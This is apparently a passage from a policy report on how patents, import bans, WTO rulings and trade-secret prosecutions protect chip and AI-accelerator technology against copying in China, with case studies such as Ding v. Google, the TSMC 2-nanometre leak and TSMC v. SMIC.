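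In certain circumstances, TRIPS requires courts to presume that a product identical to one made by a patented process was made by that process, unless its maker proves otherwise. This rule suits chips poorly because two factories can make much the same transistor through different sequences of steps.

Even if the company finds its circuit in a chip that a Shanghai foundry makes and a Beijing data centre uses, its American and European patents don't cover that manufacture or use. The company could sue in Taiwan if a foundry there made the chip and the company had a Taiwanese patent.

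Otherwise it needs a Chinese patent. It can't wait to apply until the copying starts, because an invention its owner has already published elsewhere no longer counts as new. TSMC has recently cut its Chinese filings, and is therefore giving up rights it can't claim later.

### How foreign owners fare in Chinese courts

Foreign patent owners who sue in China usually win. According to Asia IP's *Data* (2016), foreign plaintiffs won 282 of the 346 patent infringement cases they brought between 2006 and 2014, or 82%, about the same rate as Chinese plaintiffs. Written Description's *Some Transparency into Chinese Patent* (2017) describes a study of all 1,663 publicly available infringement judgments from 2014. Plaintiffs won 80% of the time, and foreign owners did better than Chinese owners on win rate, injunctions and average damages.

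But patent owners choose which cases to bring. If a foreign company has 100 possible claims, sues over the strongest 20 and wins 16, its win rate is 80%, and nobody knows how the other 80 claims would have gone. Foreign owners probably choose more carefully than Chinese owners, since suing abroad costs more, and they may avoid defendants with strong government backing. Counts of judgments also leave out cases that settled.

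Studies of patent suits often include few foreign plaintiffs. China IPR's *Patent Litigation, Local Protectionism and Empiricism* (2016) criticises a study of 471 patent cases, only 49 of which had a foreign plaintiff. The law firm data in Rouse's *Exploring the Chinese Litigation Landscape* cover 24 foreign and 767 domestic cases, so one different result would change the foreign win rate by about four percentage points.

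Newer official figures don't show how well foreigners fare in Chinese patent suits. At the Supreme People's Court's national intellectual property court, which hears technical cases, 16.9% of new cases in 2025 involved parties from abroad, Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. The court's annual report omits average damages and foreigners' win rates, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People’s Court Releases 2025 Case* (2026). China Daily reports that Chinese courts overall accepted 11,066 foreign-related intellectual property cases in 2025, up 34.1% from 2024, but that total isn't limited to patents.

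Patent damages in China are usually small by the chip industry's standards. RPX's *Changes May Increase Defendant Risk in China* explains that China has no real equivalent of American discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal documents. Patent owners therefore struggle to prove their losses and often have to accept an amount from a range set by statute. Since June 2021 that range has been about $4,600 to $772,300. If a chip cost $1 billion to develop, the maximum would cover less than a thousandth of that.

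Courts can award much more when the evidence is good, and can multiply damages by up to five for wilful infringement. China IP Law Update's *Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People’s Court Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions a trade secret case over medical scanners where the court supported a claim for nearly 200 million yuan, or about $28 million. Managing IP's *Chinese patent litigation and procedural issues* describes a partial substitute for discovery that lets courts draw conclusions against a defendant who withholds evidence.

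An injunction would matter more than damages, but Chinese courts can refuse one on grounds of national or public interest and order the infringer to pay a reasonable fee instead. A state-backed AI chip would be an obvious candidate for such a ruling. The patent owner would then receive the fee while production continued.

### The State Council's 2025 rules

Rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, that took effect on 1 May 2025 may make it harder to prove a case abroad. Anyone in China who sends evidence to a foreign court must comply with laws on state secrets, data security and technology exports, and must get official approval where those laws require it, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *Regulations of the State Council on the Settlement of Foreign-Related Intellectual Property* (2025). If an American judge ordered a Chinese foundry to hand over its process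 recipes, the foundry could reply that Chinese law forbids it.

The rules also let the government retaliate against people and organisations that take part in discriminatory foreign measures that use intellectual property disputes "as an excuse to contain and suppress China". Nobody in China may help carry out such measures, and Chinese companies can sue those who do. It is unclear whether an ordinary foreign import ban would count. If it did, a foreign company that asked for a ban would put any factories it has in China at risk.

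China IPR's *Navigating the New Chinese Regulations on Foreign IP Disputes* (2025) describes much of this as a restatement of earlier laws, though one that binds both government agencies and courts. For example, the commerce ministry already had the power to investigate infringing imports but had apparently never used it, because Chinese customs and courts could keep such goods out.

### The WTO case over suits abroad

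Chinese courts have also ordered foreign patent owners not to sue elsewhere. These anti-suit injunctions concerned standard-essential patents, which a company must use to make products that follow a technical standard such as 5G. In 2020 a court in Wuhan barred InterDigital, an American company that licenses phone patents, from seeking or enforcing injunctions anywhere in the world in its dispute with the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The court also barred it from asking any foreign court to set the licence fee. The penalty for disobeying was 1 million yuan a day.

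The European Union complained to the WTO, which set up a panel in January 2023. The panel agreed that China had an unwritten policy of issuing anti-suit injunctions and that China should have published the InterDigital decision. But it rejected the EU's main argument, because it thought TRIPS required China to protect patents only within its own legal system.

Three arbitrators reversed that part of the ruling on appeal in July 2025. The WTO's *China — Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2025) holds that a country must apply TRIPS without frustrating how other members protect and enforce intellectual property in their own territories. The arbitrators found that China's policy interfered with owners' rights to stop infringement and to license their patents, but rejected two of the EU's other claims. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China’s standard patents policy threatens TRIPS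 balance* (2026) argues that they stretched the treaty by imposing obligations across borders, and that this reduces national courts' independence.

China told the WTO that its top court had withdrawn the policy in a notice of 23 September 2025, according to a European Commission statement in EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal of its anti-suit* (2026). China IPR's *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reported no known new orders of this kind in standard-essential patent cases since the ruling. Ordinary searches of the court's websites in April 2026 did not find the notice, however, and some court materials still presented the practice as legitimate.

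The EU has since brought a second case, over Chinese courts setting worldwide licence fees without both sides' consent. The WTO established a panel for it on 19 March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*.

The 2025 award helps a patent owner sue in Germany over sales in Germany, but it doesn't extend a German patent to a chip that never leaves China. The award came two and a half years after the panel's creation, and WTO rulings generally require a country to change its future conduct, not to pay for past harm.

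### When TRIPS lets a government override a patent

A government can also override patents openly. Article 31 of TRIPS allows compulsory licences, which let someone use a patent without the owner's consent. The government must consider each case on its merits, pay the owner adequate remuneration and allow an independent review. The user must normally try to negotiate a licence first, except in an emergency or for public non-commercial use, and must mainly supply the domestic market. For semiconductors, compulsory licences are allowed only for public non-commercial use, such as chips for a government laboratory or the army, or to correct conduct that a court or agency has found to be anti-competitive.

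The security exception in Article 73 has fewer conditions, and a government using it need not pay the patent owner. The government may take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, to arms or other supplies for the military, or to a war or other emergency in international relations. A state could plausibly use this exception for military processors, but would have more trouble justifying it for accelerators used in commercial services such as shopping websites.

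WTO panels do review claims that national security justifies breaching intellectual property rules. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of the Qatari broadcaster beIN after the two countries broke off relations. It accepted that security could justify measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. It rejected that defense for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because the failure had no plausible connection to the break in relations. A state that let its chipmakers ignore foreign patents might lose on similar grounds, but they could have been producing chips for several years before the ruling.

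### American import bans

If the chips do leave China, the owner can try to keep them out of the United States. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) can issue an exclusion order, which customs officers enforce. The owner must show that the imports infringe its rights. In a patent case, it must also show that a domestic industry exists, usually through US investment connected with the patented product. The president has 60 days to reject the order.

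An import ban from the ITC can be easier to get than an injunction from a federal court, because a 2006 Supreme Court decision ended the practice of granting patent owners injunctions almost automatically. But the ITC cannot award damages for past infringement, as Donnelly points out in *Resolving American Semiconductor Challenges through Making the ITC a Preferred Forum*. Its patent rulings also don't bind American courts, though judges often find them persuasive.

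Trade secret owners can use the ITC too. In 2011 an American appeals court confirmed that the agency could act on a theft in China if the resulting goods were entering the United States. Owners can therefore challenge the use of a secret process abroad, but only by targeting the products exported to the United States.

The usual import ban, a limited exclusion order, covers only goods from the companies named in the case. If another company puts the banned chip in a server, the server can normally still enter the United States. An order against Huawei's Ascend chips would hardly affect their sales, which are mainly in China.

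### Samsung Display against BOE

The closest test so far involved OLED panels, the type of screen used in most expensive phones. BOE, a large Chinese display manufacturer, competes with South Korea's Samsung Display in this market. Like chips, these panels depend on production methods that are hard to see in the finished product. Unlike most Chinese accelerator makers, BOE had substantial business abroad, so an American ban could hurt it.

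Samsung Display filed a patent complaint at the U.S. International Trade Commission in December 2022, mostly against American wholesalers of phone parts, and BOE joined the case to defend its panels. In November 2024 a judge found that at least one product infringed claims in each of the four patents still in dispute. Samsung Display still lost because, according to the commission's *Certain Active Matrix Organic Light-Emitting Diode Display Panels and Modules* (2025), it had not shown the required domestic industry in the United States. Nvidia would probably find that requirement easier to meet, since it employs many engineers there.

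Samsung Display had filed a separate complaint in October 2023, accusing BOE of using its trade secrets. The judge penalised BOE for failing to preserve evidence, and barred it from arguing that its process for making micro-OLED screens was materially different from the one used on its main OLED lines. On 11 July 2025 the judge found that BOE had misappropriated secrets in four of the five disputed categories. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice* (2025) also records the finding that BOE had not proved that it developed the secrets independently or could have derived them from public sources.

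The judge recommended a limited exclusion order, which sources told The Korea Times (2025) would last 14 years and eight months. The ITC normally bases the length of a trade secret ban on how long the accused company would have needed to develop the secrets independently. If the judge did that here, that period is an unusually direct official estimate of the time BOE saved.

It may also be far too high. In a 2020 case over botulinum toxin, the ITC cut a recommended ten-year ban to 21 months after deciding that one of the alleged trade secrets didn't qualify for protection.

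No ban on BOE took effect. In September 2025 the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) agreed to review parts of the decision, including whether Samsung Display had an American industry that BOE could injure. The two companies settled in November, before the ITC ruled. The ITC's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Grant a Joint Motion to Terminate* (2026) ended the case on 5 January 2026 without taking a position on the findings under review.

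The settlement also covered three cases in a Texas federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, BOE Settle OLED Technology Patent, Trade Secret Dispute* (2025). Its terms are confidential, but industry sources cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Display Puts End to 3-Year 'OLED Technology Dispute' with China's BOE* said that BOE had agreed to pay patent royalties. The newspaper called Samsung Display the de facto winner.

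Both sides had reasons to settle, since BOE faced a long ban and Samsung Display had already lost one case over its lack of an American industry. If the reports are right, the litigation made BOE's panels more expensive to sell. But it didn't stop BOE from making them, and BOE had almost three years between the first complaint and the settlement to improve its production.

### Who has sued over chips

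Nvidia, AMD and TSMC are not known for suing Chinese makers of AI accelerators over patents, though a case in a Chinese court or one that settled early could have attracted little attention. All three have brought chip patent claims against other companies. Nvidia took Samsung and Qualcomm to the US International Trade Commission over graphics patents in 2014 and lost. AMD won an import ban in 2018 against the television company Vizio and its chip supplier Sigma Designs, and in 2022 it filed a complaint against the Chinese television maker TCL and the Taiwanese chip designer Realtek. TSMC's long dispute with SMIC, China's largest foundry, included patent claims but was largely about trade secrets.

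Chinese accelerators may infringe American patents even though there have been few suits. An American order would gain the patent owner little, and suing in China could provoke retaliation. The defendant might also own patents to use in a countersuit, as American newcomers did in the 1980s.

Chinese companies use patents against American ones. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, sued its American competitor Micron in California in November 2023 for infringing eight of its patents, and filed a second suit over eleven patents in July 2024. The US government had put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, but a company on that list can still own American patents and sue over them. Micron has far more American sales for a court to restrict than YMTC does, so it can't easily make an equal threat in the United States. In February 2025 the Korean press reported that Samsung had licensed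 YMTC's patents on a method of bonding memory wafers together, which suggests that at least some of YMTC's patents are worth paying for.

Micron also faced a temporary injunction in China in July 2018, when a court in Fuzhou barred it from selling 26 memory products there. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and its Chinese partner Fujian Jinhua, both of which Micron had accused of stealing its secrets, had brought patent cases against it. Micron put the affected sales at slightly more than 1% of its annual revenue.

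### Why companies rarely use the layout right

American courts have decided only a handful of cases under the special right in chip layouts, though it might seem better suited to copied chips than patents are. The United States created the right in 1984, when a competitor could photograph a chip's layers and make a duplicate in its own factory. In the best-known case, the chip designer Brooktree won about $25 million from AMD, which had copied part of Brooktree's layout and infringed its patents. An appeals court upheld the result in 1992.

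Duplicating a whole chip soon became much harder as chips gained more layers and transistors. A competitor that redraws the circuits for its own factory may produce a lawful original layout. By the time a case reaches judgment, the chip may be out of date.

The layout right still gets some use in China. The national intellectual property court's digest for 2025 has a separate category for layout cases, according to China IP Law Update. But the digest draws on only 132 cases across eight categories, including patents and new plant varieties.

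## The record of prosecutions and lawsuits over chip secrets

A patent suit usually requires an infringing product, but a trade secret case can begin as soon as someone takes the information. Police can then arrest the person and recover the files before any factory has used them, provided they discover the theft in time and the person is somewhere they can make an arrest.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

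Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centres that train its AI models. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a network card that carries data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

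The Wire China reports that Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Pasting removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and the government said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

Ding made the first uploads in the same month as a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him 100,000 yuan a month, or about $14,000, and he accepted while still working for Google. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he presented it in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. In one slide he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

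Google's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files in early December and questioned Ding by video, without realising that he was in China. An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the office. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Google learned how much he had taken only after an outsider told the company about the presentation in Beijing. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

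Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, but the theft came to light only through a tip about a public sales pitch. A thief who had made no public pitch and had taken an earlier flight would probably have got away.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or one of its agents. The government need not have asked for the theft. Ding argued before his trial that the government must have sponsored or coordinated the theft, but the judge, Vince Chhabria, disagreed, according to Courthouse News. Since 2016, a separate law has let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court.

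In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage.

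The main problem was that Ding had finished uploading the files by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with the Chinese state began that September. He met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing, and applied to a government talent-recruitment programme. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria found it very hard, at an earlier hearing, to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December, after those meetings, but Chhabria did not think prosecutors had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

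MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". But the judge, Chhabria, saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did.

The espionage charge is poorly suited to the way China supports its chip industry. A private start-up can acquire stolen files, raise money from state funds and sell to state-owned customers. The government may benefit a great deal, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the thief had that benefit in mind when taking the files.

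### A sentence of less than a year

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered.

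Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and pointed to the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). American sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for theft largely to the loss the thief caused or intended. Catching a thief before anyone has used the files therefore tends to shorten the sentence, even if using them could have caused enormous damage later.

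The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Whether the files would have helped anyone

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Both had obvious reasons for their views, and nobody tried to build anything from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to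 anyone.

The reactions of Chinese companies are more informative, because these companies had money at stake. Before the thefts, a recruiter passed on one company's concern that Google's employees might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google's systems were mostly self-developed and highly integrated. Another company rejected Ding because he lacked experience developing GPUs. In April 2023, when he had nearly all the files, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures declined to fund his project because many technical points were still missing. However, he may not have shown its staff any of Google's documents.

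In February 2023, Ding and Rongshu's chairman planned to buy a large number of AI chips rather than copy the TPU. They preferred Nvidia's A100 or H100, which the United States had restricted six months earlier. Google's documents would mainly have helped them connect the chips and run software across them. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding later hoped to work on custom AI chips with organisations controlled by the Chinese government, but he never did.

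In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the staff about Google's internal website and whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that once a person has left the job, the requirements cover documents but not knowledge. He was partly right, but a specific secret remains protected even if the employee carries it only in memory. In practice, it would be much harder to prove that someone had passed on a remembered secret than to prove that files were in a personal account.

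### Sanctions without a trial

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three others linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law in January 2023 and covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, benefit from or support a significant theft of American trade secrets. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the theft must threaten US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

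No court has to convict a company first. The president must choose at least five measures from a list of twelve. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the official entries, which list these measures against two MiraclePlus investment funds:

- The United States blocks all the fund's property within its reach and prohibits transactions with it, except for importing goods.
- American financial institutions may not lend the fund more than $10 million in any 12-month period, with some exceptions.
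- Nobody may carry out foreign exchange transactions for the fund that fall under American jurisdiction.
- Banks may not transfer money or credit for the fund where American jurisdiction applies.
- Americans may not invest in significant amounts of the fund's shares or debt.

These measures are severe for a company that needs dollars or American investors. But the entries describe the two funds as yuan funds, which can raise and invest money inside China without either. The measures also don't keep a copied product out of the United States, because of the exception for imports. An exclusion order from the International Trade Commission would. The act also allows the government to put a company on the Entity List, which would restrict its access to American technology, but the two funds' entries don't include that measure.

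MiraclePlus may not have known that Ding was offering stolen technology. It gave Zhisuan seed money for a 7% stake, but prosecutors alleged that Ding had deceived it with a false reference from a Google vice president and a video demonstrating technology that Google had built. Sanctions might still make other Chinese investors check where a founder's technology came from, particularly if they also hope to invest in the United States. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and said that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

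The government did not use the act in its first three years. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first sanctions under it, imposed in February 2026 on a Russian broker of hacking tools, the broker's company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Two rounds of sanctions are too few to show whether they deter anyone.

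### The leak of TSMC's 2-nanometre data

Taiwan has punished the theft of chip secrets much more heavily. Chen Li-ming worked on yield at a TSMC factory before moving to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. From August 2023, Chen persuaded former colleagues, including Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal documents on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with a phone. Some of these meetings took place in restaurants, according to 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026). The motive was to win equipment orders for TSMC's advanced processes, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

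Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he borrowed the logins of unsuspecting colleagues, photographed more documents and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming. The stolen material included details of the 2-nanometre process and experimental results.

In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Wu and Ko had not appealed. A Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026).

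The case is little evidence of how quickly a rival foundry could copy TSMC. Tokyo Electron doesn't make processors, and the employee who took TSMC's secrets wanted to sell machines to TSMC. Equipment makers serve many chipmakers, so knowledge of how TSMC sets up a process step could in principle help a competitor. But Tokyo Electron dismissed the employee and said in August 2025 that it had found no evidence of the information reaching third parties. Prosecutors later charged its Taiwanese subsidiary as well, for failing to prevent the theft.

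Taiwan also acted quickly. The court passed sentence ten months after the last photographs were taken, and the investigation became public before TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025. If the pictures were going to a competitor, the arrests might have stopped them while the information was still new.

### Taiwan's national core technology offence

Taiwan's trade secrets law allows up to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the thief intends to use the secret abroad. In 2022 Taiwan added offences with heavier penalties to its National Security Act for secrets involving "national core key technologies", which the cabinet lists publicly. The list includes methods of making chips at 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment.

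Stealing a secret on Taiwan's list for China or another foreign power carries five to twelve years in prison. Stealing one to use outside Taiwan carries three to ten, even if no foreign government would benefit. In Ding's case, American prosecutors had to prove a link to the Chinese state to convict him of more than ordinary trade secret theft. Under Taiwan's law, a slide promising to build a listed technology in China would be strong evidence of the second offence.

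The offence also doesn't depend on the owner's losses. This probably partly explains why Chen Li-ming was sentenced to ten years for relatively few documents and Ding to one year for thousands of pages, though the two countries' sentencing practices also differ in other ways.

On 20 July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing chip technology to transfer to China (Chen 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). It was the first national core technology case with an alleged link to China. One of the four, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents, and the case involves a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials (James 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). Prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation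 into a spy network linked to the Chinese military.

If a court accepts this account, the case will be closer to state-backed copying than Ding's was. Even then, it would be unclear how much 21 documents could help a Chinese foundry. That would depend largely on how close the foundry already was to mastering the process, though materials analysts may be looking for exactly the kind of detail it lacks.

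### TSMC against SMIC

The best-known dispute over an entire foundry's know-how began in December 2003, when TSMC sued SMIC in California. SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, hired more than 100 TSMC employees in its early years. TSMC alleged that SMIC had infringed its patents and asked some of the recruits to bring trade secrets with them. In a January 2005 settlement, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years. The companies also licensed their patents to each other through 2010, but TSMC did not license its trade secrets.

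In August 2006 TSMC sued again, alleging that SMIC had broken the agreement and was using TSMC's secrets in newer processes, including one at 130 nanometres. A California jury found against SMIC in early November 2009. Within days SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million over four years, and to give TSMC about 8% of its shares and an option to buy roughly 2% more. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, resigned.

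SMIC had already paid $135 million of the first settlement, and TSMC waived the rest, so the total came to $335 million in cash plus the shares. The second payment alone was nearly a fifth of SMIC's 2009 sales, a large sum for a company that was losing money. But SMIC's factories kept running throughout, and if the jury was right, the first settlement had not stopped SMIC from using the secrets.

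The two settlements are useful evidence about deterrence because TSMC had so much leverage. SMIC had American customers, and its shares traded in New York, so a California court could do it real harm. Even so, almost six years passed between the first suit and the final settlement. SMIC now sells mainly to Chinese customers and has left the New York exchange, and American export controls have cut it off from some foreign business. The controls make it harder for SMIC to buy machines, but they also reduce TSMC's leverage in any third lawsuit.

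TSMC also went to court over Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager who left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. He had already helped Samsung for about four years, and the order didn't stop him from joining other companies. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC. A court can forbid someone like Liang to disclose particular secrets, but it can't easily stop him from recognising which of a new employer's experiments are likely to fail.

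### ASML against XTAL

XTAL was a Californian start-up that made software for adjusting a chip's pattern so that a lithography machine prints it correctly. Several of its staff had worked for Brion, an American subsidiary of ASML that sells similar software. In November 2018 a California jury found that XTAL had stolen ASML's trade secrets, including source code. XTAL filed for bankruptcy the following month. In 2019 the court entered a judgment of $845 million, which ASML did not expect to collect in full.

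XTAL could not pay the judgment, but the lawsuit did put it out of business, which no order against SMIC ever did to that company. XTAL's founder had also set up a company in Beijing, Dongfang Jingyuan. ASML said in its 2021 annual report that this company was associated with XTAL and was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights. Dongfang Jingyuan denied wrongdoing. If ASML's suspicion is right, the lawsuit closed only the American part of the business, and the technology survived in China.

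As in Ding's case, the connection to the Chinese state was disputed. The Dutch press treated the theft as Chinese espionage in 2019, but ASML rejected any suggestion of a national conspiracy.

### Image sensors from SK Hynix

In a smaller case in South Korea, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee at SK Hynix's office in China, according to Reuters' *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026), which cites the Yonhap news agency. The employee had printed or photographed confidential documents about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras, and put some of the information in a résumé for a Chinese company in 2022. SK Hynix recovered most of the material.

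Making image sensors can involve bonding wafers together, which also matters for advanced memory, although the sensors themselves aren't part of an AI accelerator. An applicant may reveal secrets in a résumé to prove experience, and the company can learn from them even if it never hires the applicant. Cases over memory chips, including those involving Samsung and Micron, raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

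### How long the cases took

The table leaves out the Taiwanese indictment of July 2026, on which no court has ruled.

| Case | What was taken | Date of theft | Judgment or settlement | Penalty | Did the recipient stop using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC v. SMIC, first suit | Foundry processes | From about 2000 (alleged) | January 2005 | $175 million, of which SMIC paid $135 million | No, according to the 2009 jury |
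| TSMC v. SMIC, second suit | Foundry processes, including 130 nm | Continued use after 2005 | November 2009 | $200 million and about 8% of SMIC's shares | Unclear; SMIC kept producing |
| ASML v. XTAL | Lithography software | About 2014 | November 2018; final in 2019 | $845 million, mostly beyond XTAL's means | XTAL closed; ASML suspected a related company |
| SK Hynix | Image sensor manufacturing | 2022 | Appeal decided in 2026 | 18 months in prison | Unknown; SK Hynix recovered most files |
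| Google (Ding) | TPU and GPU systems, software | May 2022 to April 2023 | January 2026; sentence in September | One year less a day | No evidence of any use |
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | 2-nanometre process data | August 2023 to June 2025 | April 2026; final in July | Two to ten years in prison | Unknown |

Ding was convicted three years and eight months after his first upload, and the XTAL verdict came about four years after the theft. Leading foundries introduce a new process node every two or three years, so stolen process data would be a generation or two old by the time of a typical judgment. It can still be useful to a follower several generations behind, which may want the node that the leader has moved on from.

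An arrest can prevent use of the secrets long before a judgment, so the dates in the table make the law look slower than it is against someone still in the country. The FBI had Ding's devices two years before his conviction. But in the SMIC and XTAL cases, the recipient had built a business on the information before the owner won anything in court.

### Who gets caught and who gets punished

These cases probably overrepresent careless thieves. Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to a hall full of investors, and the SK Hynix employee put secrets in a job application. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An intelligence service that trained its informants, as the Stasi did, would presumably avoid such mistakes. The known cases may therefore understate how often secrets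 reach foreign companies and how useful those secrets are.

People who steal trade secrets are also imprisoned more often than the companies that want those secrets are penalized. Police could arrest Ding and the SK Hynix employee, but those who might have benefited from the thefts were in China. The clearest example comes from outside the chip industry. In 2014 an American court sentenced Walter Liew to 15 years for economic espionage over DuPont's process for making white pigment. Prosecutors had also charged Pangang, the state-owned Chinese company that wanted the process. An appeals court ruled that Pangang was not immune from prosecution, but the Justice Department permanently dropped the case in July 2026, 15 years after it began, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

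SMIC, XTAL and Tokyo Electron's subsidiary all faced claims directly, and each had operations or customers in the country where the case was brought. When a state-backed company operates only in China, a foreign government can usually do no more than arrest the engineers who might supply it with secrets, or cut the company off from foreign money and equipment.

Deterrence is harder to assess because it consists of thefts that never happened. Nobody knows the chance of getting caught, but if the authorities caught one thief in ten, the expected prison time per theft would be five weeks at Ding's sentence and a year at Chen Li-ming's. Penalties also vary a lot, even within the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that an Israeli citizen in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced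 only to the time already served.

A rise in prosecutions could mean that more people are stealing chip secrets, or that companies and police have become better at detecting theft. A useful test of deterrence would compare how often engineers took files before and after Taiwan toughened its law in 2022, but that requires a count of undetected thefts. The best available substitute might be internal logs from companies such as TSMC and Google, which have little reason to publish them.

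### The dispute over prosecuting economic espionage

Senior American law enforcement officials warned about Chinese economic espionage under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, and Ding's prosecutors presented his conviction as a warning to others. Kao and Tadepalli's finding that companies declined only after successful thefts gives their position some support, because it suggests that stopping a thief in time can prevent real damage. Prosecutors also say they object to engineers taking someone else's technology to China, not to engineers starting companies there.

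Critics point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began under the first Trump administration and ended under Biden in 2022. Rights groups criticised the programme, which included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin. Ding's lawyers similarly accused the government and Google of persecuting an engineer who was preparing to start a company, as many in Silicon Valley do. The jury rejected that defence on the theft counts, but its acquittal on espionage supports the narrower complaint that prosecutors were too quick to see the Chinese state behind a private business.

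Prosecutions could also backfire by persuading innocent Chinese-born engineers to leave American companies. Those engineers may lawfully take years of general skill to a Chinese competitor, and that skill could help it replicate a chip more than Ding's PDF files could.

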